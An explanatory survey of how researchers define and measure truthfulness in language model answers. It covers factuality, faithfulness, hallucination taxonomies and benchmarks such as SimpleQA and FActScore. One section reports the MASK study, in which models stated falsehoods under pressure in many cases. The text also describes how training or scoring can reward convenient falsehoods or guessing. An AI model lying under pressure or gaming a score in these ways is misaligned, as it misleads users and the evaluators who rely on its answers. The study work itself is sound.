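# Truthfulness in Language Model Answers: Factuality, Faithfulness, Relevance and Comprehensiveness

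## What it means for a model's answer to be truthful

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. People ask these models about medicine, law, history and bus times, and the answers read fluently whether or not they are right. Roughly, an answer is truthful if it is right. Researchers have defined truthfulness in several conflicting ways, largely because whether an answer is right depends on what it is compared with.

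A model can draw an answer from its training, which stores many facts and mistakes in the model's internal numbers. It can also use text supplied with the question, such as a contract to summarise, earlier conversation, or search results. Evaluators call this text the source. Engineers call it retrieval-augmented generation when a search step fetches the documents and gives them to the model.

A checker can compare a model's answer with the model's training data, with current facts, or with a document the user supplies. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, illustrates this with the Summer Olympics. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 when the latest Games took place, "Tokyo, 2021" matches the training data but is out of date, because Paris hosted the Games that summer. If the user instead supplies a document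 that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is factually true but wrong, because the question is about what the document says.

### A trip to the swimming pool

In a smaller case, someone pastes in last year's leaflet from the town swimming pool and asks what they need to know for a swim this Sunday. The leaflet gives four facts: the pool opens from 9 to 5 on Sundays, a ticket costs £6, the pool shuts between noon and one for a class, and swimmers must book. The price has since gone up to £7. The model answers that the pool opens from 9 to 5, that a ticket costs £6, and that the lockers take a £1 coin. The lockers do take a £1 coin, but that isn't in the leaflet.

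That answer contains three claims. A claim is a single checkable statement (some authors write "atomic fact"). Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. The leaflet supports the claims about the hours and the price but not the one about the lockers, so precision is 2/3. If the evidence is the actual pool, precision is still 2/3, but the unsupported claim is the one about the price. Recall is the share of facts on a reference list that the answer covers. If the list is the leaflet's four facts, the answer covers two of them, so recall is 1/2.

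A model can also abstain by replying that it doesn't know. Abstentions are awkward to score because they make no claims that could be wrong. One common fix is to leave them out and divide the number of right answers by the number of questions attempted. In the workshop talk *Beyond Factuality*, Yona (2025) gives an example of four replies to simple questions about Barack Obama. Two are right, one is wrong and one is "I'm not sure", so the score is 2/3. Yona points out that a model can raise this score by knowing more, or by getting better at declining questions it would have got wrong. Readers can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

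People can do all this checking by hand, but it is slow, so evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answer. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris found in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that judge models are commonly the measure that correlates best with human judgement. This finding only compares judge models with other measures and doesn't establish how good they are.

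The pool answer is enough to introduce four tests:

- Factuality is agreement between an answer's claims and how the world is, and the £6 ticket fails it.
- Faithfulness, or groundedness, is agreement between the claims and the source, and the lockers fail it.
- Relevance is how far the content bears on the question asked; a paragraph on the architect of the pool would fail it.
- Comprehensiveness is the share of the facts that matter to the question which the answer includes, and this is where the answer does worst, because a swimmer who turns up at noon without a booking won't get in.

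*Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) describes a more serious version of the locker mistake as a characteristic failure in advice to students. A student asks what they need to study in some country, the reference material lists documents A and B, and the model adds a plausible C or D. The country may require C, but nothing in the material supports it, and the student has no way to tell. Dejl, Barry and colleagues argue in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that in sensitive domains, leaving out a fact can do harm comparable to stating a false one.

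### Strict and broad truthfulness

Strict truthfulness is the property of asserting nothing false. Silence satisfies it, and Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, accordingly counted "No comment" as a truthful answer. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, call much the same thing narrow truthfulness. In its strongest form they define it like this:

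$$\text{Truthful} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

A system meets this definition if every statement it makes is true. It doesn't have to state any particular truth, so a system that never states anything passes. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that developers should also make a system more likely to state a truth when asked for it.

Evans and colleagues start from the narrow version because a rule needs a clear line. Nobody has a complete list of falsehoods, so a standard can only forbid statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. It also seems unfair to penalise a system for an error that no AI system of its day could have recognised. They therefore propose banning "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a contemporary system could feasibly have determined were unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood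 would vary with the context. A statement that is more likely true than false could still break the rule if its wording conveyed far more confidence than that.

Evans and colleagues also describe a "broadly truthful" system, which avoids lying, doesn't use true statements to mislead, is clear and informative, and is open about the limits of its knowledge. They want systems to be like this but think the notion is too vague to enforce. Their list leaves out agreement with a supplied document, which matters a great deal when models mostly answer from documents. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) comes closer on that point by defining truthfulness as alignment with either world knowledge or contextual sources, but its definition doesn't cover whether an accurate answer is useful.

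The phrase "broad truthfulness" has no settled meaning. A workable definition is factuality and faithfulness together, judged with attention to relevance and comprehensiveness. An answer can fall short on relevance or comprehensiveness without containing a false sentence, as the pool answer does when it leaves out the noon closure. Evaluators consider these two criteria because an evasive or one-sided answer could otherwise get a perfect score. Answering the swimmer with "I don't know" is flawless under the strict definition but poor under the broad one, because the leaflet was available.

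### Truthfulness and honesty

Honesty compares a statement with what the speaker believes, and truthfulness compares it with the facts. A passer-by who sincerely gives the wrong bus time is honest and has still said something false. Evans and colleagues put honesty in the same notation, and add a property for the beliefs themselves:

$$\text{Honest} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

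$$\text{Undeluded} := \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

A system is truthful if it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone is not enough, because an honest system can still state a false belief.

Evans and colleagues favour truthfulness over honesty as the standard for AI systems, partly because a checker can assess it without settling what it means for a program to believe something. They also see a loophole in enforcing honesty alone. If training rewards a convenient falsehood and punishes only statements that contradict the system's beliefs, the system can earn the reward by coming to believe the falsehood.

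In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that developers often report truthfulness scores as evidence of honesty, although a model can earn such scores simply by knowing more. To separate truthfulness from honesty, they wrote 1,500 test cases, each built around a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They first put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to misstate the fact. Then they asked it about the fact several times in a neutral way and took a consistent answer as its belief. A judge model extracted the stated value from each reply, and a program compared the values.

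Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Ten leading models lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The more interesting finding is that knowledge and honesty can move in opposite directions. "Belief" in this set-up means only a stable answer in the absence of pressure, so a reader who doubts that models believe anything can take the result as a measure of how far answers shift under pressure.

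The definitions conflict in some cases. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* treats lies as a subset of untruths. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will accept it. Suppose a pool shuts at five, but someone thinks it shuts at four and says five to mislead. By the second definition that person has lied, even though the statement is true. None of the four tests would detect this lie, because none of them measures beliefs.

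"Faithfulness" has two further senses that are closer to honesty than to agreement with a source. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call that reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The other sense concerns the gap between a model's inner confidence in a claim and the decisiveness of its wording, which Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measure in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. *MetaFaith* (2025) also uses "faithfulness" in this sense.

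In an example from Yona's talk, a model asked for the birthday of the economist Mark Bils gives an exact date in 1958, then a different date in the same year when asked again. The model is evidently unsure of the day, so stating one as if it were certain is unfaithful in this sense, even if the day happens to be correct. Answering "born in 1958" would be faithful. Both of these senses of "faithful" are reasonable, and neither involves comparing an answer with a document.

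### Where the vocabulary came from

The terms mostly come from research on automatic summarisation. According to Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, early text generators used rules and templates, which kept them accurate but made them somewhat less fluent. Neural networks were more fluent but less accurate. They could condense an article in new words, but the result sometimes had little to do with the article. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) called this the "faithfulness problem". Researchers came to call the unsupported material "hallucination".

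Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, drew the distinction between faithfulness and factuality that later work adopted. They took 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries of each, four by neural systems and one by the journalist who wrote the article. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked any words that the article did not support. More than 70% of each system's summaries contained such words, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries.

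The journalists presumably hadn't made anything up. Their summaries were the articles' introductory sentences, which often contained facts that the rest of the text didn't repeat. A summary can evidently be true without being faithful to its article, so Maynez and colleagues ran a second round in which annotators checked the systems' unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and web search results, and found that most were not true. The best system's summaries were faithful 26.9% of the time and unfaithful but true another 7.8%, and over 90% of its hallucinations were errors.

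A summary from another system added one true detail and one false one. It correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the article didn't give, but it named the candidate as Zac Goldwin, a Conservative MP who does not exist. Maynez and colleagues accepted additions like the date if they were true, but reported that the field had no consensus on whether such additions are acceptable.

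Not everyone adopted the distinction between faithfulness and factuality. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, still treated "faithfulness, or factuality" with respect to the input documents as one thing. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, attributed the confusion to differences in what authors take as the "fact". The two words mean the same thing if the fact is the source, but not if it is world knowledge. Ji and colleagues sided with Maynez and colleagues in keeping the two terms separate.

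A year later, usage was still inconsistent. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) noted that some authors used "factuality" for agreement with a source and others used "groundedness" for agreement with reality, which is close to the reverse of the usage above. In their example, a model that accurately summarises a bogus recipe for a cow egg omelette is perfectly faithful. They also suggest treating truthfulness as the special case of faithfulness where the reference text is a collection of true knowledge about the world.

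Chat models shifted attention from whether an answer matches its source to whether it is true. A summariser always has an article to work from, whereas most people who opened ChatGPT after its release in November 2022 typed a question and attached nothing. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how "hallucination" came to cover any departure from factual reality, in addition to its older meaning. Bang and colleagues would instead reserve the word for conflicts with the input or the training data.

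There is some evidence that the word "hallucination" now covers quite different failures. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compared methods that flag likely hallucinations from signs of a model's own uncertainty. Its four datasets covered departures from a supplied text, wrong short answers, unsupported claims in long answers, and failures to reject a false premise. The rankings of the methods barely agreed across datasets, even for the same model. The average rank correlation was between 0.09 and 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The experiment covered only three small, older models, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

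## Factuality and faithfulness as two separate tests

An evaluator can test any claim twice, once against the world and once against the source. A claim can pass both tests, fail both, or pass only one. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a short news item about the singer Taylor Swift. According to the item, American football's viewing figures have risen because she attends games to watch her boyfriend, Travis Kelce. The item also reports that her album *1989 (Taylor's Version)*, which it wrongly calls *1988 (Taylor's Version)*, was the best-selling vinyl LP of the previous year, ahead of one by the Rolling Stones.

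Suppose a model summarises this item. Depending on what it writes, its summary could contain any of these claims:

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | Her album topped vinyl sales | Her album *1988* topped vinyl sales |
| **The source does not support it** | Her album *1989* topped vinyl sales | Kelce plays for the Cincinnati Bearcats |

A summary that repeats the news item's wrong title, "1988", is faithful but false, and an evaluator who compared it only with the item would find no error. Correcting the title to "1989" makes the summary true but unfaithful to the item. The claim about the Bearcats fails both tests, because the item doesn't name a team and Kelce had left the Bearcats, his college team, years before. The remaining summary passes both tests by leaving out the title, which makes it slightly less useful to a reader who wants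 to buy the record.

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) use only three of these cases in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They built a test from news summaries and assumed that the articles were correct, so a faithful summary couldn't be false, which rules out the "1988" case. They made the unfaithful cases by adding a description to a name. After "Belfast", for example, a true addition was "a city of the United Kingdom" and a false one was "a city in America".

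*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training models to keep to their input, also lists three cases. Its example is the record of a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough, a diagnosis of pneumonia and the treatment "antibiotics". If a model writes that he is given amoxicillin, the paper classes the sentence as unfaithful but factual, because doctors commonly prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia. That seems too generous. Common practice makes the sentence plausible, but whether it is true depends on what this man was given, which the record doesn't show.

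### Contradicting the source and adding to it

A claim can be unfaithful by contradicting the document, as "1989" contradicts the news item, or by adding to it, as a sentence about Swift's birthplace would. Maynez and colleagues called these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, their London election article names Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate, but a summary described him as a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination brings in material that isn't in the document.

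The difference matters when an evaluator wants to turn the two tests into rules for a whole answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write such rules for short factual questions, where the reference $R$ is a set of correct answers that comes with the question. $R \models c$ means that the reference supports claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts $c$. An answer $a$ passes the faithfulness rule if

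$$\forall c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \models c$$

and it passes the factuality rule if

$$\forall c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \not\models \neg c \;\land\; (\text{specific}(c) \Rightarrow \text{true}(c))$$

An answer is unfaithful if it contains even one unsupported claim. It fails on factuality only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific claim, such as a date, name or number, that is untrue. The two tests give the same result for a correct answer with no added detail, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. A correct answer with a true detail that isn't in the reference passes on factuality but fails on faithfulness.

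The factuality rule is reliable only if the reference is correct. If $R$ were the misprinted news item, the answer "1989" would fail on factuality because it contradicts $R$, even though it is the album's title. The rule is a reasonable risk for quiz answers that someone has already checked, but it would be a poor rule for documents that users paste in.

### Where ignored instructions and faulty logic belong

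Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use the same two words but put more under one of them. They thought the older division into intrinsic and extrinsic errors suited programs that did one task with one source. People ask chat models open questions and expect them to follow instructions, and most of the models' hallucinations are factual errors. Huang and colleagues therefore split hallucination into factuality errors and faithfulness errors, and stretched faithfulness to cover the user's instructions and the answer's consistency with itself. Their examples show how wide the categories are:

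- **Factual contradiction:** Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone.
- **Factual fabrication:** building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.
- **Instruction inconsistency:** a user asks for "What is the capital of France?" in Spanish, and the model replies that the capital is Paris.
- **Context inconsistency:** the source puts the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary moves it to mountain ranges.
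- **Logical inconsistency:** while solving $2x + 3 = 11$, the model correctly reaches $2x = 8$ and then concludes that $x = 3$.

Huang and colleagues classify the last three as faithfulness errors, but only the Nile error contradicts a source. "Paris" is true and no document contradicts it. The user wanted a translation, though, so answering "Paris" is better described as a failure of relevance. The value given for $x$ is wrong, since $2 \times 3 + 3$ is 9, and a factuality check would catch it.

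The wide category is useful for judging whether the model did what the user asked with what the user supplied. It is less useful for choosing a check, because an evaluator needs the instruction to catch the missing translation, the source to catch the Nile error, and only the answer to catch the bad division.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, has a separate class for logical inconsistency because an answer can contradict itself whether or not it is accurate or follows instructions. In one of its examples, a model asked to describe Joe Biden's record credits him with raising tariffs on China during Donald Trump's term. This answer fits two classes anyway, because it contradicts itself and goes off topic. Huang and colleagues' arrangement has lasted better, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses factuality and faithfulness as its two types, with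 ignored instructions under faithfulness.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) extend the scheme to 11 types in *HAD*, a set of models trained to detect hallucinations. Unlike the others, they count unsupported information as an error only in tasks that require strict adherence to the given text, such as summarization but not story writing.

They also count omissions as unfaithful where the task calls for a complete account. On that view, if a model were asked to restate the swimming pool's leaflet in full and left out the noon closure, its answer would be unfaithful even if the leaflet supported every word. I think it is clearer to count omissions under comprehensiveness. Otherwise a low faithfulness score could mean that the model made something up or left something out, and those problems need nearly opposite remedies.

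### Training data as a third reference

Bang and colleagues object that Huang and colleagues overlook the model's training data. Bang's group calls a conflict with the user's input an intrinsic hallucination and a conflict with the training data an extrinsic one. It treats factuality as a separate problem, which an evaluator measures against an outside authority.

Bang and colleagues' Olympics examples show the difference between checking an answer against the training data, the world and a source document. "Tokyo" is an out-of-date answer about the latest Summer Games, but it agrees with the model's training data, so they don't count it as a hallucination. "Cape Town" has never hosted the Games, so that answer conflicts with both the training data and the world and is an extrinsic hallucination. When the Mars document is the source, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination even though it is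 true, because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues have two main reasons for this arrangement. First, people can disagree about what the facts are, whereas the text a model has processed is fixed. Second, the problems need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when uncertain will hallucinate less but gain no knowledge, while giving it retrieved documents adds knowledge.

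The argument about remedies is good. The argument about definiteness is weaker in practice, because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues build their questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models have trained on it. To test how models handle topics absent from their training data, the researchers ask about things that don't exist, such as a bookshop in Hong Kong called Storyhouse.

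Training data also contains mistakes. Bang and colleagues don't count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so by their definition a model can repeat a popular myth without hallucinating. That may be a fair account of where the error came from, but the user still gets a wrong answer. The Tokyo example is not entirely clear-cut either, because text from before September 2023 would have mentioned that Paris was due to host the 2024 Games, and a model given the current date could probably have worked out the right answer.

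### One test with a choice of reference

Bashlovkina and colleagues instead combine the two tests into one by treating truthfulness as faithfulness to a collection of true knowledge. They allow the source documents to be of any kind, such as an article, earlier conversation, a table of statistics or an encyclopedia. There is a good practical case for this view, since a checker can't compare a claim with the world directly and has to use some record of it.

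It is hard to find a collection that contains only truths. For disputed questions, Bashlovkina and colleagues use the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, and call a model's agreement with them trusted source alignment. They accept that trusted publishers sometimes make mistakes. As in the "1988" case, an answer can therefore agree with its sources and still be false, although these sources are better. Defining truthfulness as a kind of faithfulness is harmless, but we still need to ask whether the documents are right.

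Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, generalise the idea. They ask an evaluator to specify a reference world $W$ (an article, a database, the state of a chessboard), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy $P$ for resolving conflicts between sources. Given an input $x$, each claim $c$ then gets one of three values:

$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\}$$

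An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false when checked against the reference $W$. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is a hallucination if $W$ is the passage, but not if $W$ is the real world. Someone who studies summaries and someone who studies general questions could disagree about this reply only because they use different $W$.

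Valjakka and colleagues' faithfulness rule fails any claim that the reference doesn't support. Liu and colleagues would mark a claim as "unknown", not as a hallucination, if the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. The same summary can therefore fail one evaluation and pass the other, even when both use the same article as the reference.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues give the loosest definition in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They require an answer to agree with either world knowledge or the context, which can even be the made-up scenario of a maths problem. Taken literally, this definition accepts both "1988" and "1989" and rejects only the Bearcats claim. They add that following a false context is acceptable when the aim is to stick to the context but not when the aim is factual correctness, so the task has to determine which test applies.

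They use one word because they were looking for a single signal of truth inside the model. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, on plain statements about things like cities and chemical elements. The probes also worked on questions that came with a passage and on news summaries.

This is weak evidence that a model represents "true" and "supported by the text" in a similar way. The passages were presumably mostly accurate, so the true answer and the faithful answer would usually have been the same. Passages with deliberate errors would have been a better test. For the summaries, the true examples were the BBC journalists' own sentences, many of which contain details that the article doesn't support.

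### What an outdated answer and a true addition show

Two awkward cases show how the two tests differ: the answer "Tokyo" in late 2024, with no document supplied, and the correct but unsupported "2016" in the summary about the London mayoral election.

| Whose definition | "Tokyo" as the latest Games | "2016" in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Not factual; no source to compare it with | Factual but unfaithful |
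| Huang and colleagues | Factuality hallucination | Unclear, as it doesn't contradict the context |
| Bang and colleagues | Not factual, but not a hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Bashlovkina and colleagues | Unfaithful to up-to-date world knowledge | Unfaithful to the article, faithful to world knowledge |
| Liu and colleagues | Depends on the date of the reference world | Unknown, if the article is the only reference |
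| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Untruthful | Truthful, as it fits world knowledge |

"Tokyo" was the wrong answer in late 2024. Whether to call it a hallucination is mostly a matter of definition, because Huang and colleagues list out-of-date knowledge among the causes of hallucination. Either way, the developer should give the model newer information through further training or a search step.

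The labels matter when counting errors, because a developer who counts both "Tokyo" and "Cape Town" as factual errors can't tell from the total how much newer information would help. It would fix "Tokyo" but not necessarily "Cape Town", because the model had already read the right answer and either failed to recall it or should have declined to answer.

An evaluator could tell these errors apart without seeing the training data. Liu and colleagues recommend references with a fixed version, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The evaluator could compare each answer with a snapshot from the end of the model's training period and another from today. "Tokyo" would match the old snapshot but not the new one, and "Cape Town" would match neither.

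Whether a statement is factual can depend on the date and the country. Bashlovkina and colleagues give the example "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives", which was true in the United Kingdom in 2019, false there in 2023, and false in New Zealand at any time. They put the date and country in front of each question, but this raised the tested model's accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.72.

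Newer training data won't correct an outdated claim that came from the user's document. The £6 ticket price in the swimming pool answer is faithful to last year's leaflet, so the obvious fix is to give the model a current one.

The true addition is a harder case. Part of the disagreement is again about words, because researchers define "extrinsic" differently. Maynez and colleagues call "2016" an extrinsic hallucination because the article doesn't contain it. Huang and colleagues describe extrinsic hallucinations as claims that can't be verified against either the source or an outside knowledge base, which rules out a date that anyone can look up. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for conflicts with the training data and "intrinsic" for anything the input doesn't support.

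Researchers also disagree about whether the addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues argue for allowing true additions because people naturally draw on background knowledge when they summarise. A good sports report shows an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience should take account of what that audience knows. Duong and colleagues point to medical transcription, where the text has to reflect the patient's record without distortion. Someone who reads "amoxicillin" in a summary will assume that a doctor recorded it.

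These positions are compatible if the rule depends on the task, as Xu and colleagues propose. For a tool that summarises medical records, the developer should train or instruct the model to keep to the source. For a tool that answers general questions, true additions need no fix, and any evaluation that penalises them needs changing.

The effect on scores can be very large. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers to general questions from three small models. A human annotator checked them for factual correctness and found no error in about 500. Judge models then labeled the same answers. When the instructions described faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the answers the annotator had found correct as hallucinations. When the instructions distinguished information that contradicts the reference from information that is missing from it, GPT-5.4 flagged 76. Claude Opus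 4.7 flagged 84 and 54 respectively, so the two judges evidently applied the faithfulness instructions quite differently.

True additions seem to account for much of this. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from a set of answers, a judge following the faithfulness instructions wrongly flagged 23.2% of the correct answers, down from 52.9%. A developer who saw only the labels from GPT-5.4's first run might have started retraining the answering models instead of fixing the judge's instructions.

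## Checking an answer's claims against the world

To measure factuality, an evaluator needs a reliable source of facts and a rule for comparing answers with it. Both are easiest to get when a question has one short, undisputed answer. Long answers take more work because they can contain dozens of claims, some true and some not.

### Questions with one short answer

The best-known short-answer test is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI presented in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Each question needed a single answer that wouldn't change, so a question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met had to ask which city or which company. A second person answered every question independently, and Wei and colleagues dropped any question where that answer differed from the writer's. Each question also had to be hard enough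 that at least one of four sample answers from OpenAI's models was wrong.

A judge model compares each new answer with the agreed one and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the agreed answer is Wout Weghorst. His name alone is correct, and so is a sentence that adds the minutes of his goals. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because half of it contradicts the agreed answer. "I don't know" and advice to look it up online both count as not attempted.

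Wei and colleagues combine the grades into one score. If a model attempts $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $C$ right, the score is the harmonic mean of $C/N$ and $C/A$:

$$F = \frac{2}{N/C + A/C} = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

This score rewards guessing, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. One more guess adds 1 to $A$ and, with probability $p$, adds 1 to $C$, so the expected score rises when $p$ is greater than $C/(N+A)$, which is half of $F$. If a model scores 40%, any guess with a better than 20% chance of being right raises its expected score.

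One fix is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model has to be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero. None of the models Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 scored above zero under this rule.

The answer key has mistakes too. After a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% were faulty, often because the wording was ambiguous or good sources disagreed. For example, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

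Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found further problems, including 119 questions about when towns in Colombia were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates, questions that shared a source page, questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages, and questions with conflicting sources. They also evened out the topics and, where they had a choice, favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong.

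They changed the grading as well. The original judge marked a number correct only if it matched the key to the last significant figure, so it failed an answer of 8,333 for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the key had 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. An answer that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted, so a model can't raise its score by listing every plausible answer.

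Haas and colleagues tested the models without search or other tools, and got these results (in percent):

| Model | Questions attempted | Right when attempted | Score ($F$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were about equally accurate when they answered, but Opus declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions, so its score was about half of GPT-5's. Opus gave wrong answers to 16% of all the questions, compared with 44% for GPT-5. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good, Opus has the better overall result.

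These scores are for 2025 models and do not show how often they get ordinary questions wrong, because Haas and colleagues deliberately kept hard questions. The test also measures only what a model has memorised. With tools switched on, performance was nearly perfect. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a broader suite, includes a similar memory test with answers taken from Wikipedia.

### From a long answer to a score

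There is no answer key for "Tell me about Marie Curie", because a good reply could contain any of hundreds of facts. Evaluators instead start from whatever the model wrote. Suppose it wrote: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, in physics and medicine, and she is an inspiration to us all." The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into claims. This one has six: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes, one was in physics, one was in medicine, and she is an inspiration.
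2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "One was in physics" becomes "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics".
3. Set aside anything that nobody could check, which here is the claim that she is an inspiration.
4. Fetch evidence for each remaining claim from an encyclopedia or a web search.
5. Label each claim as supported or not. The evidence supports four of the five but not the prize in medicine, because her second prize was in chemistry.
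6. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims checked.

The result is factual precision. For an answer $y$ with a set of claims $\mathcal{A}_y$, of which the evidence supports $S(y)$, it is

$$P(y) = \frac{S(y)}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}$$

so the Curie answer gets 4/5, or 80%.

The score depends on fairly arbitrary choices. If the evaluator had left the opinion in and counted it as unsupported, precision would have been 4/6, or 67%. If "born in Warsaw in 1867" had been kept as a single claim, precision would have been 3/4, or 75%. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison of splitting methods in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9. Precision figures are therefore comparable only if the same program did the splitting.

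### How the procedure developed

The practice of checking each claim separately took its present form in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). Earlier researchers had often graded whole sentences, but Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's, and 71.5% in those from PerplexityAI, which used a search engine.

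Those systems are now outdated, but the patterns in their errors are still worth knowing. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. All three systems made more errors later in their answers, perhaps because one mistake led to others. A test that uses only short answers would not detect this increase.

A model can raise its FActScore by declining difficult requests, as it can with other scores that leave out abstentions. It can also raise its score by keeping to a few safe facts, because every claim counts equally. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

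Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated the work. One language model split the text into claims, and another checked each claim against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Their best automatic estimates were within two percentage points of the human scores, although the best set-up differed between systems.

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE (2024), checks claims against the web instead of Wikipedia. A language model writes search queries for each claim, sends them to Google and decides from the results whether the claim has support. As Bang and colleagues point out, this lets an evaluator check answers against current information, which a fixed collection of documents can't provide. SAFE also added a rewriting step and a relevance check for each claim. It came with a recall measure based on a target number of facts.

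Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE had inherited FActScore's instructions for splitting text into claims, which suited biographies but worked poorly on most other text. SAFE produced "claims" such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". It also split one remark about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. An evaluator who counts all four gives that remark far too much weight.

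Song and colleagues' replacement, VeriScore, extracts only claims that someone could verify. They define these as descriptions of a single event or state, with any details of time and place the reader needs to identify it. The program reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace a pronoun such as "she" with a name as it extracts the claim, without a separate rewriting step.

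The method seems to skip most unverifiable material. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from made-up stories and 2.31 from continuations of non-fiction books. When raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, that splitting an answer into claims can lose material that matters. It keeps SAFE's splitting step and adds a repair step. Three language models look for claims that have lost necessary context, and for links of time or cause between sentences that no claim captures. A model then rewrites the damaged claims and adds new ones for the missing links.

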